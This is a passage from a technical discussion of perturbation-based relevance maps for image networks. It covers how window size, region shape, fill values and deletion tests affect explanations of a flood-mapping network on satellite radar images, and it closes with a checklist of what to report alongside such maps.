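Larger regions received larger scores, since replacing more of the image changes the output more. Squares and superpixels of similar size gave scores in the same range. Scores are therefore comparable only between regions of about the same size.

Large windows also mix several structures into one score. If a river 8 pixels wide runs straight through a 128-pixel window, it fills only 6 per cent of the window, so the score mostly reflects the replacement of land. The same river fills 25 per cent of a 32-pixel window and can fill an 8-pixel window completely. The large windows gave coarse maps in which small water bodies disappeared. Overlapping the windows helped somewhat, and superpixels followed the rivers best.

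That judgment about superpixels comes from looking at the maps. The study's deletion test covers only maps made with 32-pixel windows, so it can't show whether one shape gives more faithful maps than another.

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, did measure the effect of shape, using ordinary photographs. They split RISE into its stages and tested more than 300 combinations of options on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks. For each combination, they computed the symmetric relevance gain, which is the difference between the deletion areas for the two orders of removal. The table gives the average gains in per cent. Each range covers four ways of turning the outputs into scores: those of RISE, LIME, Kernel SHAP and prediction difference analysis.

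| Regions | One score per region | Separate score per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Square grid, 7 by 7 | 14.6 to 15.8 | 16.5 to 17.8 |
| 49 superpixels | 17.1 to 18.0 | 17.6 to 18.8 |

On average, the choice of formula shifts the gain by about 1 point, and switching from squares to superpixels usually shifts it by more. The number of masks matters even more. Covering one region at a time gave 13.3 per cent with every formula, while thousands of random masks gave 24.0 to 25.8 per cent. Pihlgren and Främling conclude that when published methods are compared, an improvement attributed to the formula may have come from the regions or the masks.

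The formula can make a much larger difference when there are fewer masks or they are chosen differently. With 50 random masks, the formulas of RISE and prediction difference analysis reached 16.0 per cent, but those of LIME and Kernel SHAP reached 6.8. LIME and Kernel SHAP fit a linear model, which for 49 regions has 50 unknowns, including the constant, so 50 masks leave no spare data to average out errors. With 400 masks that each hid either very few regions or almost all of them, prediction difference analysis reached 9.0 per cent, while Kernel SHAP reached 17.3.

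Masks with soft edges produce the separate scores per pixel and make the map smoother. Song and colleagues found that merely blurring a map improved its results in two related tests, so some of the gain in the right-hand column may arise because the test gives smoother maps higher scores. Pihlgren and Främling kept the replacement fixed at ImageNet's mean colour, and their test used the mean colour of each image. Their ranking of what matters therefore leaves out the choice of replacement, which Schlegel and Hänsch examined most closely.

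### Five replacements, one network

With 32-pixel windows moved 16 pixels at a time, Schlegel and Hänsch compared five replacements:

- the lowest value in each radar channel;
- the mean of the background pixels;
- a single constant drawn from a normal distribution fitted to the pixels around the window;
- a patch from another image;
- the window's own pixels in random order.

For the last three, which involve chance, they averaged several maps.

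**The channel minimum** gave mostly positive scores everywhere, and background scored higher than water. The lowest value is at the dark end of the range, where water lies, so a square of it looks like a small, unnaturally black lake with straight edges when pasted onto land, but changes the image much less when pasted onto water. The background scores were also nearly constant within an image, whatever the window covered, whereas a measure of lost information should vary with the information removed. This is good evidence that the map mostly records the network's response to the black square, rather than how much the network relies on the surrounding land to recognise a flood.

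**The background mean** has almost the opposite effect. Over land it only smooths the surface, and over water it adds a square island. In images with little water, the relevance of the background was therefore mostly close to zero. The relevance of water was positive in some images and negative in others. Schlegel and Hänsch divided the images into five groups:

| Images | Relevance of water | Relevance of background |
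|---|---|---|
| Almost entirely water | Negative | Near zero or positive |
| Wide rivers and larger water bodies | Positive | Negative |
| Narrow rivers | Negative | Near zero or negative |
| Tiny branches and scattered water | Negative | Near zero or negative |
| Isolated spots of water | Positive | Near zero or negative |

They suggest that the sign depends on what the island covers. Bright or rough patches in a lake look less like water, and replacing them with clean land sharpens the contrast with the rest of the lake. The network then becomes more confident about the remaining water, so the replaced patch gets a negative score. Replacing clean, dark water removes good evidence, so the score is positive. This explanation is plausible but untested. One could check whether the roughness of each water patch predicts the sign.

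The groups are weak evidence that the type of scene determines the sign. Schlegel and Hänsch described each image by seven properties, four of which were averages and spreads of the relevance scores under this same replacement. They plotted the images so that similar ones lay close together, then identified the groups in the plot. Because the scores helped define the groups, the groups were likely to differ in sign. The sign does reverse from image to image, but it doesn't follow the amount of water.

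The locally drawn constant and the patches from other images gave maps similar to those for the background mean. Most pixels in the data show background, so most random draws do too, and their average approaches the background mean. Agreement among these three maps is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent methods would be. The maps differed most in images with a lot of water, where the draws more often contained water.

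**Shuffling** highlighted shorelines. It changes little in open water or a uniform field, but on a shoreline it mixes dark and bright pixels into a speckled square and destroys the boundary. A narrow river or small pond fits inside the window, so shuffling breaks up the whole object and all of it becomes relevant. The maps suggest that the network depends on both continuous boundaries and brightness, two effects that none of the constant fills could separate. But shuffling leaves every pixel value in the image, so it does not remove a feature in the sense that Covert and colleagues require, and a low score in the middle of a lake doesn't mean that the network ignores the lake.

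### What the deletion test adds

Schlegel and Hänsch also needed replacement values for the deletion test, which they used to check which maps were faithful. They first tried Gaussian noise, but the network labelled noisy regions as water whether they had shown land or water, and it no longer detected real water reliably. The network has only two classes and no neutral output, so any fill has to look like one class or the other.

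The test swaps the classes by replacing water with the mean of the image's background pixels, and background with the mean of its water pixels. At each step it computes the Dice score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true water and is 1 for a perfect match. Discarding images with heavy cloud left 44 test images, an average of about nine per group.

| Replacement used for the map | What the map ranks highest | Result of the deletion test |
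|---|---|---|
| Channel minimum | Background | Area typically above 0.7 |
| Background mean | Water, in images with wide rivers or isolated spots | Dice score of about 0.3 within the first 30 per cent removed (wide rivers) or 10 per cent (isolated spots) |
| Background mean | Background, in the other three groups | Area of about 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Local constant or patch from another image | Much the same as the background mean | Close to the background mean |
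| Shuffled pixels | Background, in the two groups with the most water | Area near 0.7 |
| Shuffled pixels | Water, in the other three groups | Area near 0.3 |

No replacement did best in every group. Schlegel and Hänsch conclude that maps which rank water above background better match the network's reasoning. The high areas for the channel minimum support their view that its top-ranked regions weren't decisive, but the test favours water-first maps for a simpler reason.

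As written, the formula for the Dice score covers the whole area of predicted water, including pixels that the test has already replaced. Suppose this area contains 1,000 pixels, all of them truly water, and the network gives each a probability of 0.9. The Dice score is

2 × 900 / (900 + 1,000) = 0.95

If the test turns half of them into land and their probability drops to 0.1, the score falls to 0.67, even if the other half is unaffected. Once all of them are land, the score is 0.18. Any ranking that puts water first will therefore make the score fall steeply early on.

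The reported curves fit this account. In the images with wide rivers, the score for the background-mean map has reached its low level by the time 30 per cent of the pixels are removed, while the score for the channel-minimum map starts to fall at about 70 per cent. Both results would occur if water covered roughly 30 per cent of these images and the score fell whenever water pixels were removed. A list of the predicted water pixels in random order, made without any perturbation, would probably do well too. The test also counts exactly the pixels that the relevance formula leaves out, so a map could correctly show how patches of water affect the water around them and still fail.

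In the images with isolated spots, the score rose again near the end of the test. Schlegel and Hänsch attribute this rise to the removal of evidence against water. But by then the test had replaced most of the land with the mean of water, and the network may have labelled nearly everything as water.

They are cautious about shuffling for a related reason. Shuffling destroys the boundaries of small water bodies, so its maps highlight them. The maps then score well on the deletion test because they rank water first, even if they do so for the wrong reason.

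### The same problem in optical satellite images

When Klotz and colleagues placed a black patch over farmland in an aerial photograph, the network became more confident of "agricultural land". They point out that one type of land often fills most of a satellite image, so a patch smaller than that area leaves plenty of similar evidence visible. A photograph of an animal more often has a few distinctive parts that a patch can cover completely. LIME has the same difficulty with satellite images. The prediction hardly changes unless a mask hides most of the superpixels, so LIME gives all the superpixels nearly equal weight.

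Satellite sensors also record bands that people can't see, where a value of zero may be impossible. Zero has no physical meaning in a thermal image, and some near-infrared radiation is always present. Klotz and colleagues therefore recommend using the mean value in deletion tests, and they also recommend removing the least relevant regions first. In an experiment on ten-band images, they scored the reliability of one such test by whether its results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. The test scored 0.61 with black and 0.64 with the mean. Removing the least relevant regions first, still with the mean, raised the score to 0.75, a larger gain than the change of fill had produced.

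The mean is a sensible default for ten-band images with many land types, but it is less suitable for the flood images. When most pixels are background, the mean of all pixels is close to the background mean, and background is one of the two classes the network can predict.

### Do different replacements answer different questions?

One reply is that the maps don't contradict each other. *Carefully choose the baseline* (2022) explains a network that estimates global mean temperature from yearly temperature maps. Changing the baseline changed both the size and the location of the relevance. The paper presents this as useful, because each baseline can address a different scientific question. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) repeats an explanation with a second baseline on Lorenz-63, a small set of equations with chaotic behaviour, and concludes that "neither picture is wrong".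 It adds that a variable may look important only because its value is far from the baseline.

Sarpong and Commey go further and regard dependence on the baseline as correct behaviour. In their view, it becomes a failure only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or present the result as the one true explanation. They advise researchers to call two explanations contradictory only after checking that both use the same output, features and baseline, and that sampling error doesn't explain the difference. By that standard, the flood maps differ mostly because they measure different things.

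This is right about the arithmetic, as the linear example with the black, grey and white squares shows. It works well when the replacement corresponds to a question someone would ask. Replacing a patch with the background mean shows what the network would predict if the patch were average land, which could matter to someone mapping a flood. Shuffling shows whether the arrangement of the pixels matters. Using the channel minimum shows how the network responds to a black square, which few users want to know.

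The reply is weaker when the edited image is so unusual that the network's output is unreliable, because naming the question then doesn't make the answer useful. Nor does naming it help readers who want to learn from the map what the network relied on, and most readers will assume the map shows this unless the caption says otherwise.

*Carefully choose the baseline* suggests that a single uninformative baseline should be enough for classification, because the classes already fix what the prediction is compared with. The flood network is a counterexample because it classifies pixels, yet none of the tested fills was neutral between water and land.

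### What to report with a relevance map

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for any study that uses attribution, among them the output explained, the definition of a feature, the baseline, the number of samples and known failure modes. For a map made by perturbation, the cases here suggest reporting at least the following:

- **Output:** the class and the scale (logit, probability or log-odds). If the output is itself a map, state which pixels the score averages over and whether it includes the replaced ones.
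- **Regions:** their size, shape and stride, and how overlapping scores were combined.
- **Replacement:** the exact value or sampling rule, whether it comes from one image or the whole dataset, and what the network predicts when the fill covers the entire image.
- **Randomness:** the number of masks or samples, and how much the map changes when the procedure is repeated.
- **Display:** the meaning of the colours and any smoothing, clipping or rescaling.
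- **Test of faithfulness:** its replacement, its order of removal and the number of images.

Relevance maps need a colour key because papers use different conventions. Schlegel and Hänsch show supporting regions in blue and disturbing ones in red, the reverse of the colours that Zintgraf and colleagues used. Schlegel and Hänsch also describe their deletion test inconsistently, specifying windows without overlap in the description of the test but overlapping ones in the caption of the results.

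A usable caption for the flood network might read: "Average fall in water probability over the predicted water outside each window. Windows are 32 pixels, moved 16 pixels at a time, and filled with the mean of the background pixels in each channel. Blue means the probability fell." If the caption didn't state the fill, a reader could not tell whether a blue field means that the network uses the land or that it reacted to a black square.

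A second map with a different kind of fill is worth the extra runs. The background mean and shuffled pixels would make a more informative pair here than the background mean and patches from other images, because those patches also mostly show background. Where the two maps differ, the user can check the edited images and their predictions to see what the fill put there.
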